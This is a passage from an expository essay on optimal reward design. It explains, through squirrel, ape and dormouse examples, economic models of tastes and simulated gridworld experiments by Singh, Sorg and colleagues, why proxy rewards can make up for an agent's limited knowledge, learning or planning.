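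For the squirrel with γ = 0, for example, the shaping reward is −Φ(s). This is the same whether the squirrel eats the nut or buries it, so no potential can change its choice. The bonus for burying works because it changes which policy is best for the squirrel.

Some agents fail because their model of the world is wrong. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, the agent can't see food from a distance, and its model wrongly predicts food in places where it has found some before. It gets stuck following the plan that is best according to this model. Shaping wouldn't change which plan is best, so the agent would stay stuck. A lasting reward for doing things it hasn't done recently gets it unstuck.

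Sorg proved that potential-based rewards can express only some of the preferences that reward functions in general can. If two routes of equal length have the same start and end, a potential-based reward adds the same total to both. An unrestricted reward function can favour one of them, for example because the other passes through a place where the agent tends to make mistakes. But if an agent's only flaw is that it plans too few steps ahead, the right potential corrects the flaw completely. A squirrel that valued the future but couldn't plan as far as winter would bury its nut if a buried nut had a high enough potential.

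### Six kinds of agent

Whether a proxy reward helps therefore depends on the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, worked out a general scheme for comparing agents with different limits. In their setting, an engineer designs the agent, and the engineer's goal plays the same part as fitness.

Their scheme uses θ for everything about an agent other than its reward function, such as its learning rate or how far ahead it plans. The engineer may leave θ at some customary setting, find the best θ that the available computing power allows, or, in theory, use the best θ of all, with no limits. In each case, the agent's reward can be either the engineer's own goal or whichever reward function serves that goal best. This makes six kinds of agent, labelled A to F. (The letter A here means one of the six, not agents in general.)

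We can put numbers on all six in the squirrel example if we give the squirrel one adjustable setting, ε, the probability that it chooses at random between eating and burying. Many artificial learners have a setting like this to make them explore. Suppose its usual value is 0.2. The table shows expected fitness.

| | Customary θ (ε = 0.2) | Best feasible θ | Best θ without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
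| Fitness-based reward | A: 1.06 | B: 1.3 | C: 1.8 |
| Best available reward | D: 1.54 | E: 1.6 | F: 1.8 |

Squirrel A wants to eat its nut, but because it sometimes acts at random, it buries the nut 10 per cent of the time. Its expected fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.06. Squirrel B does best by always choosing at random, since it then buries the nut half the time. D and E have the bonus for burying, and E does slightly better because it never acts at random. Squirrel C listens for jays, eats the nut if it hears any and buries it otherwise, for 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. (E can't do this because the bonus doesn't depend on what the squirrel hears.)

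Each step to the right or downwards in the table widens the range of agents to choose from, so it can't lower the best fitness available. In general, then,

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E

The scheme doesn't rank B against D. Whether better settings or a better reward function helps more depends on the agent.

Sorg and colleagues say that rewards *mitigate* an agent's boundedness when B < E ≤ C, meaning that a well-chosen reward function beats the fitness-based one even after the engineer has made every other feasible improvement. The squirrel's bonus meets this condition, closing 0.3 of the 0.5 gap between B and C. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the condition also holds for many other agents and environments. Finding the best feasible θ is usually impractical, so their experiments compare A with D instead of testing this directly. Some of the gains they report could therefore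 come from rewards making up for poorly chosen settings.

The paper also conjectures that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a proxy reward. It states this as E and F performing equally well, but E looks like a slip for C. The paper's reason is that an unbounded agent can already maximise the original goal, which would make C and F equal. If E and F were equal, the right reward function would make up for every limitation, and the squirrel is a counterexample, with 1.6 for E and 1.8 for F. Sorg's thesis redraws the table with only four agents and states as fact that the two corresponding to C and F perform equally well.

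No agent can do better than C, whatever its reward function, because C by definition already has the best possible rule for turning experience into action. But "unbounded" is a very strong condition, since it requires C to act from its first day as if it knew how common each kind of environment was and what to do in each. Even a long-lived, intelligent animal is very far from this and could still benefit from proxy rewards.

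At the opposite extreme, rewards make no difference to an animal that always acts at random. Sorg and colleagues expect a good reward function to help most between these extremes, and one of their simulations shows this pattern. So a little more ability to learn could make proxy rewards more useful to very simple animals, even if they are less useful to highly capable ones.

### Other places to store inherited knowledge

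The formula varies only the agent's reward function and holds the rest of the agent fixed, but natural selection can change any heritable trait. It could give the squirrel an innate policy of burying nuts instead of a reward for burying them. Or it could raise γ, so that the squirrel cares about the future, and build in a high starting value for a buried nut. In the one-year example, a squirrel with any of these three designs would bury the nut and have an expected fitness of 1.6.

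A high starting value and a bonus can lead to different fitness if squirrels live longer. Suppose they live for ten years and find one nut each autumn. In a valley with jays, the squirrel with the high starting value loses its first nut, learns that burying is useless and eats the other nine, for a fitness of 9. The squirrel with the bonus buries and loses a nut every year, so it has no offspring. In the other valleys both have a fitness of 20, so average fitness is 17.8 with the high starting value and 16 with the bonus.

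Now suppose jays raid every valley in the first year and never come back. The squirrel with the high starting value gives up burying too soon and ends with 9 again, while the squirrel with the bonus keeps burying and ends with 18. Selection should therefore favour starting values where an animal's own experience is a better guide than its inheritance, and rewards where early experience is misleading. Play is a plausible case for a reward, because a young animal may have to play for a long time before it benefits.

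The line between a reward and an innate policy isn't sharp either. Sorg describes a reward function that gives 0 for one prescribed action in each situation and −1 for anything else. An agent with this reward carries out the prescribed policy in any environment. At the other extreme, a reward function can give 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and leave the agent to work out how to reach it. A reward for having a nut in the ground is closer to the second kind, since each squirrel still has to learn where the soil in its valley is soft enough to dig.

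Sorg suggests that this flexibility lets reward functions carry over to new environments better than fixed policies do. But a reward affects behaviour only through learning or planning, which can be slow and resource-intensive, while an innate policy works immediately. Robson's comparison of 100 utilities with 4,950 separate choices gives another reason to expect rewards instead of fixed policies. It doesn't favour rewards over starting values, though, because an animal could inherit 100 of those just as easily.

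Searching over reward functions alone may also miss the best agent. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian proposed a broader standard, which defines the best agent as the best program a given machine can run, whether or not it uses rewards. Sorg acknowledges that such an agent does at least as well as the best reward-based one. The thesis also proves that, for one type of planning agent, a suitable reward function can produce any policy, so searching only over reward functions need not reduce performance. But the proof ignores the resources needed to find the reward function and compute it, and animals need resources for both. The optimal reward problem can therefore show what rewards should look like in an animal that learns from them, but not why animals learn from rewards.

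Engineers have also begun to search over more than reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes methods that design what an agent senses, or the conditions in which it trains, together with its reward function. Selection has always adjusted animals' senses, learning rules and starting values alongside their rewards. If it has adjusted them well, real animals resemble agent E more than agent D, and we would overestimate how much selection gained by using proxies if we replaced only their proxy rewards with fitness-based ones. The fair comparison is with B, an animal whose other traits evolved to suit a fitness-based reward.

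## Economic models of why people want things other than descendants

Economists have worked out the exact best reward for some very simple agents. They came to the problem by asking why people want things other than descendants. Economic theory describes a person as choosing whatever scores highest on a utility function, which natural selection presumably shaped. Yet people want food, sex, prestige, a comfortable temperature and a good view for their own sake. A rational person who wanted only descendants would still eat in order to have them, so a separate desire for food seems unnecessary.

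The economists' models borrow an idea from the study of firms. The owner of a firm can't watch everything the manager does, so the owner offers a contract that rewards the manager for doing what is good for the firm. In the evolutionary version, "Nature" takes the owner's place and an individual takes the manager's. Nature picks the individual's utility function, and the individual then chooses freely. Rayo and Robson point out that Nature, unlike the owner, can shape the individual's preferences, but it can't tell the individual anything.

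"Nature" here is shorthand for selection among inherited utility functions. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, justify using this shorthand when mutation supplies enough variety and the fitness of a utility function doesn't depend on how many individuals have it. A desire for status may not meet the second condition, since not everyone can have high status.

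### Tastes as corrections

Samuelson and Swinkels model a single decision, in which an ape finds food in a dangerous place and must either take it or go without. The ape succeeds, meaning it survives to reproduce, with probability p if it takes the food and q if it doesn't. It sees only a rough signal of each probability, s_p and s_q, and turns both signals into estimates with the same rule, φ. The ape gets utility 1 from success and 0 from failure, plus an extra utility y from taking the food, whatever happens afterwards. This y is the ape's taste for food, and the problem is to find the value of y that gives the highest fitness.

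The solution depends on two differences:

Δ = p − q, the true advantage of taking the food

δ = φ(s_p) − φ(s_q), the advantage as the ape judges it

The ape takes the food when y + δ > 0, so it is undecided when δ = −y. Suppose a mutation makes y slightly larger. Nothing changes when the ape has a clear preference. The mutation matters only in close calls, where δ is almost exactly −y, and there it tips the ape towards the food. On average, this changes the ape's chance of success by E{Δ | δ = −y}, the mean true advantage in those close calls. If this number is positive, a stronger taste would raise fitness, and if it is negative, a weaker one would. Fitness is therefore highest when

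E{Δ | δ = −y} = 0

This is Samuelson and Swinkels's Proposition 1. It assumes that the true advantage never falls, on average, as the judged advantage rises.

Putting y = 0 into the formula shows that the ape should have no taste for food if and only if E{Δ | δ = 0} = 0. In other words, whenever the two options look equally good to the ape, they must be equally good on average. An ape with poor information can meet this condition. It will make mistakes, but a taste for food would not reduce them. An ape that fully understood how the world works would meet the condition for every act, which is why Samuelson and Swinkels hold that a fully informed agent should value only its descendants.

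In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the ape sees it exactly. Going without food always gives a 1/3 chance of success, but the ape's sign of this is useless, a random number between 0 and 1. The ape takes both signs at face value. When the signs are equal, p averages 1/2, so the food is better by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 although the ape sees no difference. More generally, when the ape judges the advantage to be t, p averages (1 + t)/2, so

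E{Δ | δ = t} = (1 + t)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + t/2

This is zero at t = −1/3, so the best taste is y = 1/3. The ape succeeds 50 per cent of the time without a taste for food and 52.5 per cent with the best taste. If it knew the true value of q, it would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste makes up for a little under half of what the ape loses by not knowing q.

### What the strength of a taste measures

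It would be natural to expect the best taste for food to match the average value of food, or at least the ape's average error about it. Another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples shows that it need not match either. Suppose that

E{Δ | δ = t} = a + bt

where a and b are positive. This is zero at t = −a/b, so the best taste is y = a/b. Here a is the food's true advantage when the ape sees no difference, and b measures how closely the truth follows the ape's judgement.

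Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. When the ape judges the advantage to be 0.6, the true figure averages only 0.4. If most food looks this good, the ape usually overrates food. But it is too pessimistic in close calls, so the best taste is still 0.2, which pushes it further towards eating. If b is only 0.1, the best taste rises to 1, as much as success is worth to the ape. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this strong taste with the urge to blink, which people can resist for only a few seconds. People are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

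An ape whose estimates of both options are right on average may still need a correction. Suppose an option is usually poor but occasionally excellent. The excellent cases are obvious, so the close calls are mostly poor cases. The ape then does best with a slight distaste for the option.

The best utility for an act therefore depends on how much the agent misjudges the act's marginal effect on fitness, not on how much the act contributes to fitness. An act can be vital and still need no reward of its own. For example, if people like sex and know how courtship leads to it, selection need not add a liking for courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from the pleasure of sex that people are better at working out how to get sex than at calculating its benefits.

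The error can also differ from one setting to another, and the best taste differs with it. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak on the table with a steak at the end of a hunt. A hunter who thinks a trip is too dangerous is often right, but someone who thinks a meal is unnecessary is less reliable, because famine can follow many good years. In one of their numerical examples, the best push towards an option is 1/8 when it is out of sight and 3/8 when it is in front of the agent. A pleasure of 1/8 from accepting the option, plus a discomfort of 1/4 from turning it down when it is in view, produces both values. They suggest that this is why people put the cashews away before dinner, and why someone may avoid a temptation they know they would resist.

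### Old facts and local facts

Rayo and Robson's 2012 paper, which they marked as preliminary, gives a formula for combining long-standing facts, such as the value of fatty food, with local ones, such as where the prey is this morning.

Their notation differs from Samuelson and Swinkels's. Here y is fitness, x is what the individual does, s stands for the long-standing facts and t for the local ones. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, an individual who knows only t will choose as well as one who knows both s and t if its utility function is

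U = y + α(x, s)

The term α is a reward or penalty for the act itself, regardless of the outcome. Two of the conditions are that better circumstances make every kind of effort more productive and that one kind of effort doesn't undermine another.

A made-up dormouse shows how the formula works. It has to decide how much fat, x, to put on before winter. Its fitness is −(x − σ)², where σ is the amount that this winter will require, so both too little and too much are bad. Past winters point to 10 grams and this autumn's signs point to 4, but past winters are three times as reliable a guide. The best choice is therefore ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4 = 8.5 grams. A dormouse that cared only about fitness and knew only this autumn's signs would choose 4. Rayo and Robson's formula adds a penalty for departing from 10 grams:

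U = −(x − σ)² − 3(x − 10)²

The dormouse now feels a pull towards 4 with a weight of 1 and a pull towards 10 with a weight of 3, so it settles on the weighted average, 8.5. The weight of 3 is the ratio of the two reliabilities. If past winters were no guide, that ratio would be zero and the dormouse would do best to care only about fitness.

Rayo and Robson use the same reasoning to explain why hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are the greater total danger because hikers encounter far more of them. A hiker will hardly ever learn anything that makes approaching a bear worthwhile, but often has a good reason to cross a river. Evolution therefore does better to build in a strong fear of bears and leave river crossings to the hiker's judgement.

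The formula can be read as giving the dormouse two desires, one for fitness and one for a certain amount of fat, but fitness itself depends on x, so the same utility function can be split up in other ways. The dormouse would make exactly the same choices if it wanted only to have ¼σ + 7.5 grams of fat, which is three quarters of the way from what the winter requires to 10 grams. Rayo and Robson do prove, however, that the best utility function can't be fitness alone, except by coincidence.

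Rayo and Robson's theorem requires a lot of the individual, who must work out from the local facts how each act affects fitness. It also doesn't show why selection would favour this arrangement over others that work equally well, such as an automaton rewarded only for the one right act in each situation. They suggest that an animal that draws its own conclusions is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of instructions, but they call this argument speculative. They accept that the arrangement in humans may be "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of ancestry.

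### Why expected and actual happiness may differ

A utility function can also change during a person's life. In 1998 the psychologists Schkade and Kahneman found that students in Michigan expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied with their lives than people in Michigan, although students in the two places were about equally satisfied. Psychologists distinguish *decision utility*, which guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, which a person gets from the result. Schkade and Kahneman treated the gap between the two utilities as a mistake, but Robson and Samuelson show that selection could favour it.

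Their explanation starts from two physical limits. The brain can produce only so much pleasure, and it can't reliably tell apart two pleasures that are nearly equal. Robson and Robalino compare it to a voltmeter, which is useful only if the user sets it to the right range. They calculate that an animal that can sort outcomes only into "high" and "low" will pick the worse of two random outcomes at least a quarter of the time. If it can sort them into ten grades, with the cutoffs in the right places, it makes this mistake one time in twenty. An animal with few grades should therefore concentrate them where its choices usually lie, and shift them when its circumstances change.

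Suppose that a good choice early in life adds 5 to fitness and a poor one adds 3, and that the best choice later in life adds 4 on average, with luck raising or lowering the result. In Robson and Samuelson's solution, the young individual expects to be happy if its total fitness passes 9 and unhappy otherwise, which gives it a strong reason to choose well. Later, the threshold moves to 4 above its early gain, which means 9 after a good start and 7 after a poor one. The individual then has an equally strong reason to choose well in both cases, and an even chance of ending up happy.

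An individual that foresaw this adjustment would have no reason to choose well the first time. In the model, it leaves more descendants if it wrongly expects its early choices to affect its later happiness. The Michigan students' answers fit this account, but they also fit Schkade and Kahneman's simpler explanation that people thinking about California pay too much attention to the weather. Robson and Samuelson show that the error could be useful, but not that selection produced it.

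### One rule for every belief

The most doubtful assumption in Samuelson and Swinkels's model is that the ape uses the same rule φ for every sign. If it had a separate rule for each sign, it could learn to ignore the useless one and would need no taste for food. A better single rule wouldn't help, because any rule that gives higher estimates for higher signs makes an ape without tastes take the food exactly when s_p exceeds s_q, so it makes the same mistakes.

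Samuelson and Swinkels accept that nobody uses one rule for everything. Their argument depends only on animals meeting more kinds of situations than they have rules for. They also argue that tastes are much easier to evolve than knowledge. Some animals happen to like carrots slightly more than others, and selection can act on this difference directly. A brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A would have to arise by trial and error among vastly more possibilities. They add that a summary of scientific knowledge of nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do.

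This is a good reason to expect animals to lack detailed innate knowledge, but it doesn't rule out simple innate errors. An ape that had no taste for food but always overestimated its advantage by 1/3 would behave exactly like the ape with y = 1/3. Such a bias seems no harder to evolve than a taste. The two apes would differ only if they could learn, just as the squirrels with a high starting value differed from those with a lasting bonus.

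### Vromen's objections

Vromen criticises Robson's early papers, which compare animals that have utility functions with automata whose genes fix every choice. He objects that Robson gives no evidence that such automata ever competed with human ancestors. He also thinks Robson overlooks a third possibility, that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, each responding to particular cues with quick rules of thumb. An animal could behave flexibly by switching between these mechanisms, without any general ability to compare options. On this view, the mechanisms produce a person's preferences for particular goods, and these preferences can change during life, so they can't be the fixed starting point Robson assumes.

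Separating primary from secondary rewards answers part of this objection, because preferences for particular goods, such as a brand of ice cream, are mostly secondary. Vromen himself accepts that basic emotions may be fixed. Proposition 1 applies to any mechanism that weighs two options and misjudges close calls, even one that deals only with food, so it does not require a general-purpose mind. But it does not explain behaviour produced by reflexes or by rules that involve no weighing.

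Vromen also questions Robson's argument that storing 100 utilities takes fewer resources than storing 4,950 choices between pairs of foods. He sees no reason for an automaton to store its choices in pairs. It could store a single ranking, but a ranking of foods is already a simple utility function, so this helps Robson's case. Vromen's stronger objection is that an animal with a utility function has to spend effort comparing its options every time it chooses, whereas Robson counts the ability to compare as a one-time burden.

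His remaining objection is that Robson proved only that successful animals must choose *as if* they had the right utility function, which an animal could do with nothing like a utility function in its head. Robson and Samuelson (2026) examine how evolution may have shaped economic preferences in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, and their recent research bears on this objection. According to Robson and Robalino, Robson and Samuelson call utility "substantive" if it is measurable brain activity that drives choices instead of just describing them. More tentatively, Robson and Samuelson suggest that people may also feel this activity as pleasure.

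The main evidence that Robson and Robalino cite is a 2014 experiment by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz. They offered two monkeys many choices between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble, and used the choices to calculate how much each monkey valued different amounts. They then recorded the monkeys' dopamine neurons as the animals received unexpected juice. The neurons' firing rates rose with the amount of juice along much the same curve as the calculated values.

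This is better evidence than choices alone, but it comes from two animals and one kind of reward. A match between firing rates and choices also doesn't prove that the firing causes the choices. Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine mainly serves learning or mainly produces wanting. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain normally puts all options on a single scale of value.

### Ignorance and limited ability

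Proposition 1 solves the optimal reward problem for an ape that makes one decision in its life. Fitness is the ape's chance of success, the available reward functions differ only in y, and the best y depends on how the ape misjudges. The squirrel's bonus for burying a nut serves the same purpose as the ape's taste for food.

But the animals have different weaknesses. The ape chooses perfectly given its beliefs, but some of them are wrong, and the dormouse lacks only knowledge of past winters. In the reinforcement-learning account, an agent may also have too little time to learn, or be unable to plan far enough ahead, and knowledge alone doesn't solve these problems. A chess beginner can know all the rules, and know that only checkmate counts, but still be unable to foresee a checkmate thirty moves away. Such a player does better by also caring about keeping the queen.

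The claim that a fully informed agent should value only its descendants therefore holds only if the agent can also work out what follows from its information. Samuelson and Swinkels's ape can do this because it has one decision with two options, but an animal with a whole life to plan might know everything relevant and still need proxy rewards.

Samuelson and Swinkels consider learning in one extension of their model, where they ask why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose each trip across a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns to avoid it. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning and will keep crossing until a snake bites, so a built-in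 fear of snakes is worth more than a built-in fear of mushrooms.

The two accounts predict tastes for different things. If ignorance is the main problem, animals should have tastes for things whose value they can't see, such as nutrients or a mate's immune system. Tastes should usually be weaker where an animal's information is good, though Samuelson and Swinkels construct one exception. If limited learning and planning are the main problem, animals should have tastes for things whose benefits come much later, even when the connection is easy to understand. Many real drives fit both descriptions. A small child doesn't know what sugar does for the body, and even with that knowledge couldn't plan how a meal now would help produce grandchildren.

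## Simulated worlds searched for the best reward function

By definition, the best available reward function does at least as well as a fitness-based one, but it might not do any better. To measure the difference, Singh and colleagues built small simulated worlds, gave learners thousands of different reward functions and counted how much each learner ate.

### Food, water and thirst

Hungry-Thirsty, one of the two worlds in their 2009 paper, is a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and which corners these are varies from one life to the next. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

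The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method, with a discount factor of 0.99. It updates values much as the child did on the way to the plum tree, but it stores a separate value for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally takes a random one. Each life lasts 75,000 steps.

A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each with several learning rates and several rates of random action, and kept each function's best score. This comes close to the fair comparison between agents B and E, because the fitness-based rewards also had well-chosen settings.

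The best reward function they found was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A fitness-based function would have the same number all the way across each row. Here a hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty, so the reward function penalises thirst, although thirst is no part of fitness. (The bottom row says less about thirst, because agents are rarely in either of its states.)

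Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell on both sides. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but those agents drank so much that they ate too little.

The penalty helps with credit assignment. Under a fitness-based reward, a drink earns credit only through a later meal, and often no meal follows. In a later version of this world, the food and water are between 5 and 16 steps apart. Over 5 steps, the agent has a 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again. Over 16 steps, the chance is 19 per cent. With the penalty, a drink raises the reward immediately. The agent still has to learn where its own food and water are, and successful agents learned values that led them back and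 forth between the two.

People who design rewards by hand often miss the workable range. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for their version of Hungry-Thirsty. Sixteen wrote one that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

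### What subtracting a constant can do

Singh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fitness-based reward. The simple kind gives a positive reward for each step without hunger and 0 for each step with hunger. The general kind can give the steps with hunger any lower number, such as −0.01. Both kinds rank whole lives in the same order, because every life has the same number of steps. But the best simple reward did very poorly in Hungry-Thirsty, far worse than the best general one.

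This is probably because the agents start with values close to 0. If a hungry step gives −0.01, trying an action pulls that action's value below 0, so untried actions look better and the agent works through them. If a hungry step gives 0, nothing pushes the agent to try anything new until it happens to find food.

A proxy reward can look useful merely by lowering every reward, which matters when judging other experiments. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) searched 312,130 reward functions in each of two worlds, using Q-learners whose fitness was the number of steps they spent at a food source. In one world, where the food moved every 1,250 steps, the best agent rewarded only for food scored 1,587 over a life of 5,000 steps. Adding a penalty modelled on chronic pain raised the best score to 4,143.

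The agent computes this penalty by estimating, from its recent rewards, how likely it is to be in pain. But in the chronic version, bad signs are equally common with and without pain, so the estimate stays at about 0.78 throughout life. The penalty is therefore constant, and the reward function is still fitness-based by Singh and colleagues' definition.

In the other world, where the food stayed in one place, the same constant raised the score from 1,859 to 2,266. The best of all the reward functions, which also used expectations and comparisons, scored 2,311, so about nine tenths of the total gain required no proxy. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem in their Q-learning experiments by comparing the best reward function with the best fitness-based one of either kind.

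### Boxes that are empty for half a life

The second world has the same grid, with a box in each of two corners. When the agent opens a closed box, the box stays half-open for one step. The agent can eat any food inside only during that step, after which the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, in which the reward can depend on hunger and on whether each box is open, half-open or closed.

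The experiment had two versions. In the first, an agent lived for 10,000 steps, and closed boxes contained food throughout. In the second, an agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did in the first half of its life could directly add to its fitness.

In the 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues, when the boxes always held food, the best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half-open, depending on the state of the other box, and slightly less than 0 otherwise. When food came late, the best one gave −0.01 with a box half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening a box therefore raised an agent's reward by 0.04 even when the box was empty.

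When food appeared only after the first 10,000 steps, the best fitness-based reward function gave −0.01 for every hungry step. Until then, opening a box brought the same reward as walking into a wall, so the agent had no reason to practise. When the food arrived, it still had to learn that boxes were worth opening. The agent with the best reward function overall already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and it ate at a nearly steady rate from then on.

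An open box stays open for ten steps on average, and walking between boxes usually takes fewer. The agent with the best reward function ended up running back and forth and eating from both boxes, while the fitness-based agent mostly waited beside one. As with drinking, some reward functions encouraged opening boxes too strongly, and their agents opened boxes more often but didn't take the time to eat.

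Singh and colleagues see this as a simple model of play. The result shows that a reward can be useful because of what it leads an agent to learn, even if the agent can't benefit from that learning until thousands of steps later. But the agent gets this reward for one specific event and has no general curiosity. The search could find the reward because food eventually appeared in boxes in every simulated life.

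### A forager that returns to an empty corridor

In the foraging world, which Singh and colleagues added in 2010, the agent's main problem is a false picture of the world. The world is a 3-by-3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and once the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square.

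This agent counts what has followed each action in each situation, treats these frequencies as probabilities, and calculates the best plan from them at every step, rather than using Q-learning. It assumes that an action it has never tried will change nothing. It chooses at random only when several actions look equally good.

Singh and colleagues looked for the best mixture of two rewards. One is for eating. The other is for doing something the agent hasn't done recently, and its size is

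1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after 2 steps gives 0.5, and repeating it after 50 steps gives 0.98. The table shows how many worms the agents ate on average in a life of 10,000 steps.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
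| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The fitness-based agent does far worse than one that acts at random, and following it through its life shows why. At first it has no experience of food, so every action looks equally worthless and it wanders at random. Eventually it finds and eats a worm, say at the end of the top corridor. Its counts now show that walking there leads to food.

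The next worm appears in the middle or bottom corridor, so the top one stays empty until the agent eats elsewhere. But the agent's model uses only what it can currently sense, which doesn't include where it has just eaten. It walks back to the end of the top corridor and finds nothing. If it has found a worm there on one visit out of two, it estimates the chance of a worm there at 1/2. After another failure the estimate falls to 1/3, and after 98 more it falls to 1/101.

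The estimate keeps falling but never reaches 0. The agent has never found food in the other corridors, so its model predicts none there, and even a 1 per cent chance in the top corridor makes going back the best plan. Because the actions no longer look equally good, the agent stops choosing at random, which was the only way it explored, and the worm stays uneaten in another corridor. Singh and colleagues say the model "hallucinates" food.

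A longer life hardly helps the agent. Sorg and colleagues ran the same kind of agent for 200,000 steps, and its average eating rate works out to 1.7 worms over the whole run.

The best reward function makes the agent's false model less harmful without correcting it. Each return to the top corridor lowers the reward for returning again soon, while the reward for going elsewhere grows, so the agent ends up searching the corridors in turn. It has to do this all its life, because the worm keeps moving and the model never improves enough for the agent to find it otherwise.

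Eating provides very little of this agent's reward. The 409 worms it eats bring in 409 × 0.147, or about 60. If its actions earned only half the maximum reward for not having been taken recently, they would bring in nearly 5,000 over the same life, and eating would account for about 1 per cent of the total.

The gap between 1.1 and 408.7 exaggerates how much the agent gains from a proxy, because the fitness-based agent is badly designed. It has no built-in random actions to get it unstuck. A designer who could adjust that setting would get at least 60.5 worms by making the agent act at random all the time. The best reward function improves on this baseline at most sevenfold, which is still a large gain. Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent that remembers which corridors it has checked. It ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful agent with the best reward function,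 so the reward made up for much of the missing memory but not all of it.

### Matching the reward to the weakness

The forgetful forager is one of five cases in which Sorg and colleagues gave an agent a weakness and searched for a reward function to compensate for it. In another, the agent can see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The worm is never more than 8 steps away, so an agent that plans 8 steps ahead can always work out how to reach it.

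Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward function separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent acts at random, and no reward function helps. At depths 8 and 9 the fitness-based reward is as good as any other. At the depths in between, rewarding actions the agent hasn't taken recently helps it explore systematically until a worm comes within its planning range. In some cases this helps as much as planning two steps further ahead. This experiment comes closest to testing the idea that agents need proxies because of their limits, since it changes only the planning depth, and the gain from a proxy disappears once the agent can plan far enough ahead.

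The Dark Room world has a worm in one of the two right-hand corners and a dark room in the middle. The room covers two squares that the agent can't tell apart, so its model treats them as one. Under the fitness-based reward, the agent keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The agent eats 0.0138 worms per step.

The best reward function here penalises the agent for being where its recent predictions have been wrong, which Sorg compares to anxiety. It also gives a small reward for rarely tried actions, because every agent starts out with a bad model and might otherwise avoid everything. With this reward function, the agent takes the long way round the dark room and eats 0.0895 worms per step, about 99 per cent of the best possible score for an agent that avoids the room (0.0903). An agent that could keep track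 of its position in the dark would probably do better by walking straight through.

In the Windy world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the agent's model can't represent that the wind depends on where the worm is. The fitness-based agent tries to push past the fan and eats 0.0335 worms per step. The agent with the best reward function goes around the fan and eats 0.0806, close to the optimum of 0.0826.

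Sorg and colleagues then tested each world's reward function in the other world. The Dark Room's reward function scored 0.0782 in the Windy world, and the Windy world's did as well in the Dark Room as the Dark Room's own. Even a version with rounded weights worked in both. The two worlds are similar, but these results suggest that a reward that compensates for a flaw in the learner can help wherever that flaw causes trouble.

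The last case, Acrobot, is a standard problem, not one Sorg and colleagues invented. A learner has to swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line, in as few steps as possible. The learner is limited because it can store only approximate values, at a resolution the designer chooses. Rewarding the height of the tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest. From many starting resolutions, it also helped more than any further change in resolution did. This is some evidence that good rewards do more than make up for badly chosen settings.

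### Longer lives and different learners

If proxy rewards compensate for an agent's limits, the best proxy should change when those limits change. Sorg tested this by varying how long the agent lived in a simulated world with worms and fish. A worm adds 0.04 to fitness and a fish adds 1, but to catch a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it. A Q-learner needs about 12,000 steps to learn to do this.

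In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward function makes worms attractive and fish unattractive, as it did for the bird that had only 80 days to live. From 26,000 steps onwards, it makes fish attractive and penalises eating worms, so that the agent saves them for fishing. Sorg compared this reward function with the best one based on fitness, which could include an added constant. Agents with the fitness-based reward didn't switch to fish until lives were about 40,000 steps long. In longer lives they still scored about 450 points less, though this is a smaller share of the total the longer the life.

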